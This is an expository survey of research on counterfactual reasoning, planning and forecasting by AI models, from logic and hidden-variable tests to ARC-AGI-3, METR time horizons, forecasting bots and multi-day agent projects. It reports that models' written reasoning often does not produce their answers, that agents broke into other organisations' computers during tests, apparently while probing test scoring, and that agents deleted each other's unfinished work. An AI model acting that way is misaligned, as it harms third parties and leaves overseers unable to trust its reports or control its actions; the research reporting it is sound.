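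Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralised. Without the word "must", the first argument is the one that children master at about age four: A or B, not B, therefore A. The models may have recognised this familiar form and missed the difference that "must" makes. If so, they would be doing with words what the cached robot does when it slows down at a corner because that corner looks like others.

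When the models could answer only yes or no, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, was correct 89.5% of the time on the uncontroversial patterns, where guessing would score 50%. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised most scores. GPT-4 Turbo went from 87.2% to 91.5%, and some weaker models gained about 20 points. Holliday and colleagues judged the answers against the views of logicians and linguists and did not test ordinary people, who might make some of the same mistakes.

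These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are not a guide to present systems. More capable models scored higher on the test, with a correlation of 0.85 with a broad test of knowledge and 0.75 with a test of school mathematics. Many newer models also learn to reason at length before answering, which helped on this test. The best models of 2026 therefore probably no longer confuse the two locations of the keys, but this is an inference from the trend, not a measured result. It is harder to predict whether they still contradict themselves about Fido, because even the GPT-4 models did so when reasoning step by step.

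Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, found a mistake that resembles guessing in young children. They gave GPT-4 and other models of its time short texts about invented things, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. If a text says only that Zorg could have been a stew, the correct answer to "What is Zorg?" is that the text does not say, and a model that answers "a stew" has mistaken a possibility for a fact. The models handled plain statements well but were much more likely to make mistakes when the texts used "could have been" or "if".

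### Judging possibilities and preparing for them

A language model that judges every such sentence correctly might still prepare for only one outcome when it has to act. The reverse could also happen, since the chimpanzees protected their food without judging any sentences. Comparing language models with chimpanzees would require giving the models a task like the forked tube.

Suppose an AI agent has to collect a parcel that will arrive at one of two depots, and booking a van costs much less than missing the parcel. An agent that prepares for both outcomes will book a van at each depot. In a second version, the agent learns in advance which depot the parcel will reach. If it still books two vans, it is probably following a general rule about being careful. In a third version, a parcel arrives at each depot, which tests whether the agent can manage two bookings at all. The experimenter would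 also need to disguise the problem, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the forked-tube experiment and of people who carry both an umbrella and sunscreen.

A 2006 experiment by Sarah Beck and colleagues suggests why it is worth testing action separately. They showed children a toy mouse that could run down either of two slides. After the mouse had gone down one, even three- and four-year-olds could often say where it would have been if it had gone the other way. The children found it harder to prepare for the next run by putting a mat at the bottom of each slide.

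## Experiments on counterfactual reasoning in language models

Some three-year-olds could answer a counterfactual question about where a toy mouse would have been if it had gone down the other slide. Judea Pearl places such questions on the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, and a system that does well on the lower two may still fail on the third.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the three levels of causal reasoning with a garden sprinkler. The lowest level is association, which is inferring one thing from seeing another. If we find the sprinkler off, is the grass likely to be dry? Perhaps not, since the gardener may have turned it off because it was raining. The second level is intervention. If we turn the sprinkler off ourselves, will the grass be dry? The answer may differ, because our turning it off is not evidence of rain. The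 third level is the counterfactual. If the sprinkler is on and the grass is wet, would the grass have been dry had the sprinkler been off? That depends on whether it has also rained.

Pearl writes the three levels as P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(yₓ | x′, y′). The last is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. Suppose a delivery robot arrives Y minutes late. Each of its X stops adds a minute and traffic adds U minutes, so Y = X + U. Nobody records U, which averages 0 because traffic is sometimes lighter than usual and sometimes heavier. On Tuesday the robot made 2 stops and arrived 5 minutes late. The counterfactual question is how late it would have been that day with 4 stops.

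1. Infer the hidden facts of the case. Since 5 = 2 + U, traffic added 3 minutes on Tuesday. Researchers call this step abduction.
2. Change one factor. Set X to 4 and leave U at 3.
3. Recompute. Y = 4 + 3 = 7.

Someone who skips the first step and sets U to its average of 0 will answer 4. That is how late a robot with four stops would be on an average day, so it is the right answer to a question about an intervention but the wrong one for Tuesday.

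### Why blame needs the third level

The second level is enough for an agent deciding what to do, because it only has to estimate what each action would cause. People assign blame afterwards, when they know the outcome. Suppose a driver going at 50 kilometres an hour hits a cyclist. Would she have hit him at 30? Figures for drivers in general can't settle this, because the answer depends on how icy the road was that evening and how suddenly he swerved, which an investigator has to infer from the skid marks and the damage. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that questions of this form arise in law, citing the "but for" test of whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's action.

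Pearl thinks machines will need the same ability. In a 2018 article for The Wall Street Journal, he and Dana Mackenzie argued that a machine must reach the third level to assess and talk about responsibility, credit and blame. They imagined a self-driving car that works out after an accident what would have happened if it had acted differently. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reports that Pearl expects causal reasoning could even make machines moral entities, with a capacity for free will and evil. He has suggested looking for robots that tell each other they should have acted otherwise, as footballers do when a teammate fails to pass. Such a complaint is useful only if the teammate can work out what would have happened after a pass and act on that next time.

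Still, the answer to a counterfactual question does not determine who is to blame. Frankfurt's Jones seems responsible even though he would have done the same thing whatever he had been about to decide. The driver's blame also depends on whether she should have foreseen the danger. More plausibly, a being needs counterfactual reasoning to understand blame and learn from it.

### Hidden numbers in computer programs

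Many tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models do not require the first step, inferring hidden facts. For example, researchers have asked models what 27 + 62 would be if people counted in base 9. The answer is 100, which equals 81 in base 10, and a model can calculate it without this step. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that such tests measure reasoning about interventions and overstate how well models reason about counterfactuals.

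Their own test uses short computer programs. Each program takes a number x, which the model is given, and at least one hidden number. In one program, the hidden number r lies between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. The task is to work out what the program would have returned for 10, given that it returned 19 for 16.

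To answer, the model has to infer r from the program's output. If r were 5 or more, the program would have returned at least 80, so r is below 5 and 16 + r = 19. Therefore r is 3, and for 10 the program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. A model that assumed r had its average value of 5 would answer −5.

In some programs, several hidden numbers are consistent with the information given to the model. The model must then give every output that could have resulted. This resembles the forked-tube task, in which a child has to allow for both exits.

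Vashishtha and colleagues paired each counterfactual question with a question about an intervention that used the same program but revealed the hidden numbers. OpenAI's o4-mini and other models trained to reason at length answered the intervention questions almost perfectly. When the numbers were hidden, o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers for 90.2% of programs with long chains of "if" conditions and 74.4% of those with "while" loops, which repeat steps until a condition fails. With three hidden numbers, the figure was only 42.3%. Across the tests, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet lost 25–40% in accuracy when they had to infer the hidden numbers.

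The gap was smaller on word problems. In one, six catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off and an unstated fee per tray, cost $353.88, and the task was to work out what eleven would have cost. The discounted trays account for $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray, so eleven would have cost $648.78. The language model GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the fee was stated and 68.6% when it was not.

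The models' written reasoning suggests why they failed. Some assumed an arbitrary value for the hidden number because the problem seemed too complex. Others tried every value or split the problem into needless cases. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini separately rate how well each piece of reasoning followed the three steps and how accurately it computed. Larger Qwen2.5 models computed more accurately but did not follow the steps more closely.

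Part of the gap may come from counterfactuals taking more work. An intervention question requires running a program once, while a counterfactual requires working backwards and then running it again. With three hidden numbers, many combinations may fit, and missing one makes the whole answer wrong. Ratings were also low for trying every value of r, although this is a valid method when r can only be a whole number from 2 to 8. A model that can run code could try them all in a fraction of a second.

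### Training models to infer what is hidden

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple "if" conditions. One group learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, and another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each exactly correct final answer. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter version answered counterfactual questions exactly right.

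| Type of program | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditions (familiar) | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer conditions (new) | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers (new) | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops (new) | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Imitation and reinforcement both helped greatly on familiar programs, but the benefit of imitation mostly disappeared when the program's structure changed. Reinforcement, but not imitation, also improved the models' results on word problems, even though they had trained only on code. The small model trained with reinforcement beat an ordinary Qwen2.5 model ten times its size on programs with simple or longer conditions and came close on the other two types.

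Reinforcement therefore seems to have taught the models a method they could apply elsewhere, though far from reliably. They still failed on about nine in ten programs with loops. According to the ratings, many of their remaining mistakes were calculation errors made while following the right steps.

### Learning counterfactuals from examples

When a commercial language model answers a counterfactual question correctly, it may be repeating something in its training data. In their 2018 article, Pearl and Mackenzie placed the machines of the time on the lowest level. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post, quotes a later interview in which Pearl says he had to reconsider his proof that observation alone cannot answer causal questions. He had not allowed for text that already contains causal information, which a program can cite.

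*Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each sequence listed pairs of X and Y that followed the equation Y = βX + U, with a new β for each sequence and a different U for each pair. The sequence then identified one pair and gave a new X for it. To predict the new Y, the network had to estimate β from all the pairs and reuse the U of the chosen pair.

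The networks learned to do this for sequences they had not seen. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, made the smallest errors and needed the fewest examples. When Miller and colleagues removed its attention layers, which let a network copy and combine information from different places in a sequence, it did no better than always guessing the average. Networks with more layers and more varied training data did better. Transformers also learned some nonlinear equations.

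Miller and colleagues prove that in such cases a network can find the answer by transforming the observed numbers. Subtracting Y = βX + U for the actual case from the same equation for the imagined case removes U:

Y′ = Y + β(X′ − X)

For the delivery robot, β is 1, so Y′ = 5 + (4 − 2) = 7. A network could make this calculation without representing the 3 minutes of traffic. A correct answer shows that the network used the facts of the particular case, but not that it inferred the hidden cause as a separate step.

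The result is evidence against the claim that a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence cannot, in principle, answer counterfactual questions. It provides little evidence about everyday counterfactual questions. The proof assumes that the observed numbers determine U exactly, whereas skid marks may fit several accounts of an accident. The networks also received thousands of sequences with the same causal structure, whereas a person wondering how a day might have gone differently has no list of similar days governed by the same equation.

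### When the premise is false

A counterfactual question may also ask a model to set aside something it knows. To say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it were in Rome, a model has to accept the false premise but still use its knowledge that Rome is in Italy. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested models on questions like this, which require combining an altered fact with a stored one, in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*.

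In these experiments, models made two recurring mistakes. They often ignored the premise and answered from stored knowledge. In other cases they relied so heavily on the premise that they failed to use a stored fact they still needed. Simple fine-tuning encouraged shortcuts or damaged their stored knowledge. Including counterfactual examples in the original training helped models answer counterfactual questions but could make them worse at factual ones.

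Larger models are not necessarily better at this. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that they often rely on stored knowledge over conflicting information in the text they are given, though this varies with how coherent and reliable the text seems. In Pearl's terms, the question about the Eiffel Tower concerns an intervention, because there is no hidden fact to infer. But a model that cannot keep to a false premise will also struggle with counterfactuals about a particular case. When asked what would have happened if the driver had braked, it may answer as if the driver had not braked.

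### Open-ended questions

In the tests so far, someone decided beforehand which factors matter. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used questions that leave this decision to the model, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. They collected 611 questions from sources including the *xkcd What If* website and an alternate history forum, and kept 220. About half concern science and technology, a third history and society, and the rest combine the two.

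Such questions have no single right answer, so Wang and colleagues scored the explanations. The language model GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims, identified the causal links the answer drew between them, and checked each link. For example, a link from fewer smartphones to fewer mobile websites passes only if the answer clearly states both claims and connects them in that direction. The first score is the share of links that pass. For the second score, GPT-5.4 rated the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for the question, such as whether it kept to the premise and explained the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two, as a percentage.

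GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%. The others scored between 52.0% and 56.3%. All six did better on the links in scientific questions than on those in historical and social ones. An answer that merely restated the question scored 6%. Instructions to reason explicitly about causes raised GPT-5.5's score by only 2.6 points.

Wang and colleagues also examined weak answers, those with a final score below 60%. The most common fault in every model was a gap in the causal chain, where the answer asserted a consequence without explaining how it would come about. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Drift from the premise affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30–39% of the other models'.

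GPT-5.5's score of 64.6% is not the share of its claims that were true. The first score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether they are true, so a well-explained falsehood could score well. An answer can lose marks on the second for leaving out things the question did not ask for. In the example that Wang and colleagues print in full, the question is what would have happened if the United States had used women as combat pilots in the Second World War. The model's answer discusses pilot shortages, resistance from commanders and the effect on women's rights after the war. It scored 5 out of 10 on average, partly because it did not compare American women pilots with Soviet ones or explain how the military would have come to admit women.

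The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the order stayed the same and the scores changed by an average of 0.6 points. The automatic scores also agreed fairly well with human scores, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human scorers. But there are no scores for human-written answers, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of a well-informed person.

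### What newer models have overtaken

Wang and colleagues gave the same six models two older tests. The models scored about 90–93% on IfQA, which asks short-answer questions after a counterfactual premise, and 77–86% on CounterBench, which formally specifies the causes in each question. The early impression that language models cannot handle counterfactual wording at all is therefore out of date.

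Progress on another older test, CLadder, looks slower. It asks yes-or-no questions from all three of Pearl's levels, so guessing would score about 50%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports 71.0% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 76.3% for GPT-5.2 without its medium reasoning setting. Programs generate CLadder's questions, and the paper uses the test as a case study in the difficulties of that method, so some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the questions.

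*What General Intelligence Requires* claims that by early 2026 models had improved at familiar questions about interventions but not at counterfactuals. High scores on CounterBench do not refute this, because Vashishtha and colleagues regard it as a test that gives the model all the information it needs. The scores they report themselves would be better evidence, but those come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones. The stronger models probably do better on short programs with hidden numbers, given how much reinforcement learning helped a small model. It is unclear whether they still lose accuracy when a fact is hidden.

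### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

Vashishtha and colleagues judged how models reasoned by reading what they wrote. This is reliable only if the written reasoning produces the answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether it does by altering the reasoning.

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 6, writes that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, and answers 102. The experimenter asks again, but starts the model's reasoning with a planted mistake, that 7 × 6 is 32 and the total is 92, and lets the model continue. If it answers 92, the planted reasoning has changed its answer. If it keeps 92 in its reasoning but answers 102 without explanation, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction, something other than the written reasoning produced the answer.

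The study tested twelve openly available models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. It counted a model's reasoning as faithful if the reasoning agreed with the answer, both with and without a planted mistake, and if the mistake changed either the reasoning or the answer. The reasoning could change position partway through, but only if it identified what had been wrong. By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful, mainly because of inconsistency after the planted mistake and less often because the mistake had no effect.

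Under this definition, a model that openly pointed out the mistake and returned to 102 would count as unfaithful, because neither its conclusion nor its answer would differ from the first time. This is harsh, since a careful person would respond the same way. But most failures were inconsistencies, so this cannot explain most of the result.

Faithfulness ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and larger models were not always more faithful. Faithfulness was lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in law (70%). Han and colleagues found no significant relation between faithfulness and accuracy after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

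Reinforcement learning may widen the gap between a model's reasoning and its answer. Han and colleagues compared versions of two models trained only by imitation with versions also trained by reinforcement learning. Faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. This is probably because the reward depends mainly on the final answer, so training does not penalise reasoning that fails to lead to it.

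This is relevant to the small Qwen models, which improved most at counterfactuals when Vashishtha and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning. Their written reasoning also followed the three steps most closely, but they may not have reached their answers that way. The answers are firmer evidence, because a model that reliably gives −7 for the program with the hidden 3 must be using the output of the first run in some way, whatever reasoning it writes.

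## Planning by AI agents in tests and in use

Researchers can judge a model's plan without trusting its written reasoning, which may not be what produced the plan. A program can carry out the plan and check whether it reaches the goal.

### Stacking blocks

One classic puzzle has three blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If you start by lifting C off and putting A on B, you can't move B onto C because A is on top of it. If you start by putting B on C, A is trapped under both. The shortest solution is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on B. Anyone who completes one part of the goal without checking what it blocks will have to undo that work.

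*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) proposed testing language models on puzzles of this kind. Most earlier claims that models could plan were based on everyday tasks, where a model might retrieve a plan from its training data. The puzzle instructions, which appear in *ARBOR* (2026), state what each action requires. For example, a model may pick up a block only if its hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it.

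A disguised version of the puzzle changes only the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast", so the solution above begins with feasting C from A and then succumbing C. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty such vocabularies, some made of nonsense strings like "tltezi", and *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses labels like "act3". A program that searches through possible moves finds the same solution whatever the names are, but a model that relies on remembered descriptions of people stacking blocks loses its cues. A rat that looked ahead should have changed its behaviour when experimenters made its food unappealing, whereas a system that looks ahead should not change its plan when the words change.

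Valmeekam found that even the best early language models did badly at both versions, and for some years researchers cited such results as evidence that language models cannot plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with newer models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp argue that this is no longer true. They generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle and had a program check every plan. The new block puzzles have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models could not run code. The table shows the number of tasks solved by each model and by Scorpion Maidu, a search program that won part of a planning competition in 2023.

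| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Every model still solves fewer planning problems when the names in them are disguised, but the loss has shrunk from all of GPT-4.1's solutions to a quarter of GPT-5's and 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

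Gemini may have recognised some of the disguised puzzles. Its written reasoning often identified the original puzzle in four of the eight kinds and never in the other four. But its score fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others, so recognition does not seem to explain its success.

A correct plan can also require little foresight. In the block puzzles, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up. This routine solves any such puzzle, including the one with A, B and C, without the model having to notice which block would trap which. The model still has to keep track of many blocks over a long series of moves, but it doesn't have to compare possible futures. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle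 unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and the search program Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini's score would fit a weakness at looking ahead, although these tasks are clearly hard for the search program too.

### Long solutions and hard ones

Researchers at Apple reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reports that models trained to reason at length fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. One of its puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

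Some critics blamed the random sampling of tokens, since a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that wrote each move correctly 99.5% of the time would get 255 moves in a row right only about 28% of the time. The Apple researchers replied by turning sampling off. DeepSeek-R1 then failed at eight disks. With sampling, it had solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and failed at nine. It also failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. So sampling was not the main cause, though a model that always picks the most probable token can still make mistakes in a long answer.

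*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a different test, in which several models wrote, with very high accuracy, a program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. The test was preliminary and may have measured memory, because that program appears in many textbooks. The comment argues more convincingly that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The fifteen-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, but each follows from a simple rule, so solving it may take less foresight than planning six moves with three blocks.

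Newer models have become much better at producing long plans. Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 with 1,729.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games from the organisation ARC Prize. Unlike someone solving a block puzzle, the player starts without knowing the rules or the goal, and has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score was 0.50% when ARC Prize released them in March 2026.

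On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the software that connected it to them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two set-ups differ in what the model retains between turns. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. If it works out on turn 5 that a switch opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have lost the information by turn 6. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

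Memory seems to account for most of the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game when it kept its reasoning. No leading model on that game's official leaderboard had got past the first level. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% score better reflects what it can do with software designed for it.

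The number of actions Astra took is more relevant to prospection than its score. ARC Prize had counted the actions that about 500 members of the public needed. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. A system that learned each game by trial and error, as the cached robot learned about corners, would have needed many more. A player has to infer the rules from little evidence and work out what follows from them to finish in so few actions.

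Astra's notes also contain what look like plans. One lists, in order, three changes to make to two of the game's mechanisms. In a further test, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs that searched for routes and modelled how the patrols moved, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. This is very close to what the predicting robot does, except that Astra built the world model itself during the game. It also avoids some of the doubt about written reasoning, because Astra can act on the results of a program it runs, whereas a note may not affect its next move.

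ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are far simpler than the real world. Their mechanics are also deterministic. A player may be unsure of the rules at first, but once it knows them, it can predict the outcome of each action. The games therefore don't test whether a system would guard against an unlikely danger, such as by slowing down in case a child is there.

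### How long a task takes

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon. METR first establishes how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, not how far ahead the model looks. A model that completed 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of day-long tasks would have a time horizon of two hours.

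In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but it regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

These hours measure a person's working time. They do not mean that the model worked for 16 hours or represented anything 16 hours ahead. Checking 400 invoices might take a clerk two days even though no invoice depends on the one before, whereas a chess player might need ten minutes to find a move that only makes sense because of a position eight moves later. A model's time horizon could therefore rise because the model makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them, without looking any further ahead. Long software tasks probably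 require some planning, so a longer horizon is indirect evidence of planning, but it does not measure how much the model does.

### Forecasting events

Forecasting contests use questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters. These systems, usually called bots, combine one or more language models with searches for news and data.

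Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. The best AI had come third in the spring Cup. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

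A high place in the Cup partly reflects persistence. Each Cup asks about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and the entrants who stay closest to the truth for longest earn the most points. This favours anyone who answers every question and keeps updating their forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, but also 33rd against the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

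Metaculus ran a more controlled comparison between January and April 2026. A team of leading bots and a team of ten professionals answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a team that gives 60% to an event that occurs, when its opponents give 70%, scores 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals were slightly ahead but the difference could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

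In a third comparison, published in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But the superforecasters last made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

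Metaculus tells its own bots to describe one scenario in which the answer is yes and another in which it is no, and then to give a probability. This calls for something like the ability that the forked-tube experiment tests in children, and the resulting text does represent two incompatible outcomes. However, Metaculus decided that the bots should consider both, and a bot might not use the scenarios to get its probability. If governments in similar positions lost nine elections in ten, a bot could give this government a 10% chance of surviving from that count alone, without working out how it might do so.

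Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that such counting matters a lot. It attributes the bots' main advantage to how much research they can do in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The article also compares the recent tournaments to "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head contests.

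### Forecasting the effects of an action

A bot can give a good forecast, such as a 10% chance of a child behind the wall, without choosing what to do about it, like the weather station that only forecasts frost. Some companies act on their bots' forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bets where its AI disagrees with a prediction market, and that its initial $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. A bet on an election hardly affects who wins, but a robot that slows down at a corner changes its chance of hitting a child. To choose a speed, the robot has to forecast what would happen at each one.

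Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes three kinds of question:

- A plain question asks whether the Democrats will win the next election.
- A conditional question asks how likely a bad economy is if they win.
- A causal question asks whether their winning would make the economy worse.

The second and third questions can have different answers. Voters may elect the Democrats *because* the economy is already bad. A Democratic win would then be a sign of a bad economy without causing it. The slow delivery robots near schools raised the same problem. An agent that chose its actions from conditional forecasts alone might speed up there to have fewer children around.

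When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters, though nobody had measured this. One way to get closer to a causal answer, such as how an election result would affect the economy, is to make a separate forecast for every combination of the relevant facts, including whether the economy was already weak. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. The answer will still be wrong if the list leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy.

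Causal forecasts are hard to check because only one of the alternatives happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can save a game, change only one thing and play on many times from the same point, so they can compare an AI's forecast with what each choice leads to.

### Projects that last for days

Agents have begun to take on long projects outside tests. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security's report, people had to intervene in more than half of the agent's successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure may include both supplying a password and replacing a bad plan, but only replacing a bad plan would suggest a failure of foresight.

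*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of an unreleased Claude model translated 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner is an engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Up to 64 copies ran at a time, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers a year. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired.

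Sumner did much of the planning. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the program's structure, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. Bun also already had tests that make more than a million checks. An agent that can run such tests after every change doesn't need to predict much, because it can fix whatever fails and run them again, much as the can-collecting robot Herbert responded to whatever its sensors registered next.

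Some of the work did involve reasoning about later events. Sumner had separate copies of Claude look for ways in which each piece of new code might fail. One found that the program would release a block of memory while another component was still using it, and that this component would later release it again. The code had passed the compiler's checks but had not yet run. This type of error is well known, so the copy may have recognised a familiar pattern, but it also described what would happen, in order, and why.

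The agents were worse at anticipating their effects on each other. Two minutes into the full translation, one copy ran a command that sets aside all the unfinished changes in a shared folder. Another copy ran the command that restores them, and then a copy ran one that deletes unfinished work. Sumner solved this by forbidding such commands, so the agents did not need to foresee the problem themselves. In more serious incidents in 2026, agents broke into other organisations' computers without authorisation during tests. It is unclear whether they considered harm to others, though METR concluded that the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's scoring worked.

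Agents have done much worse where no test can show them whether they are succeeding. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the unpublished papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

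Both agents made plans and then abandoned them. One had set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents then stuck too firmly to their weak approaches. They had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and the copies of the model that acted as referees never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing direction. Bratman thinks a planner should keep to a plan until there is good reason to reconsider it. By that standard, the agents should have kept to their schedules, which they dropped without good reason, and reconsidered their methods after the reviews.

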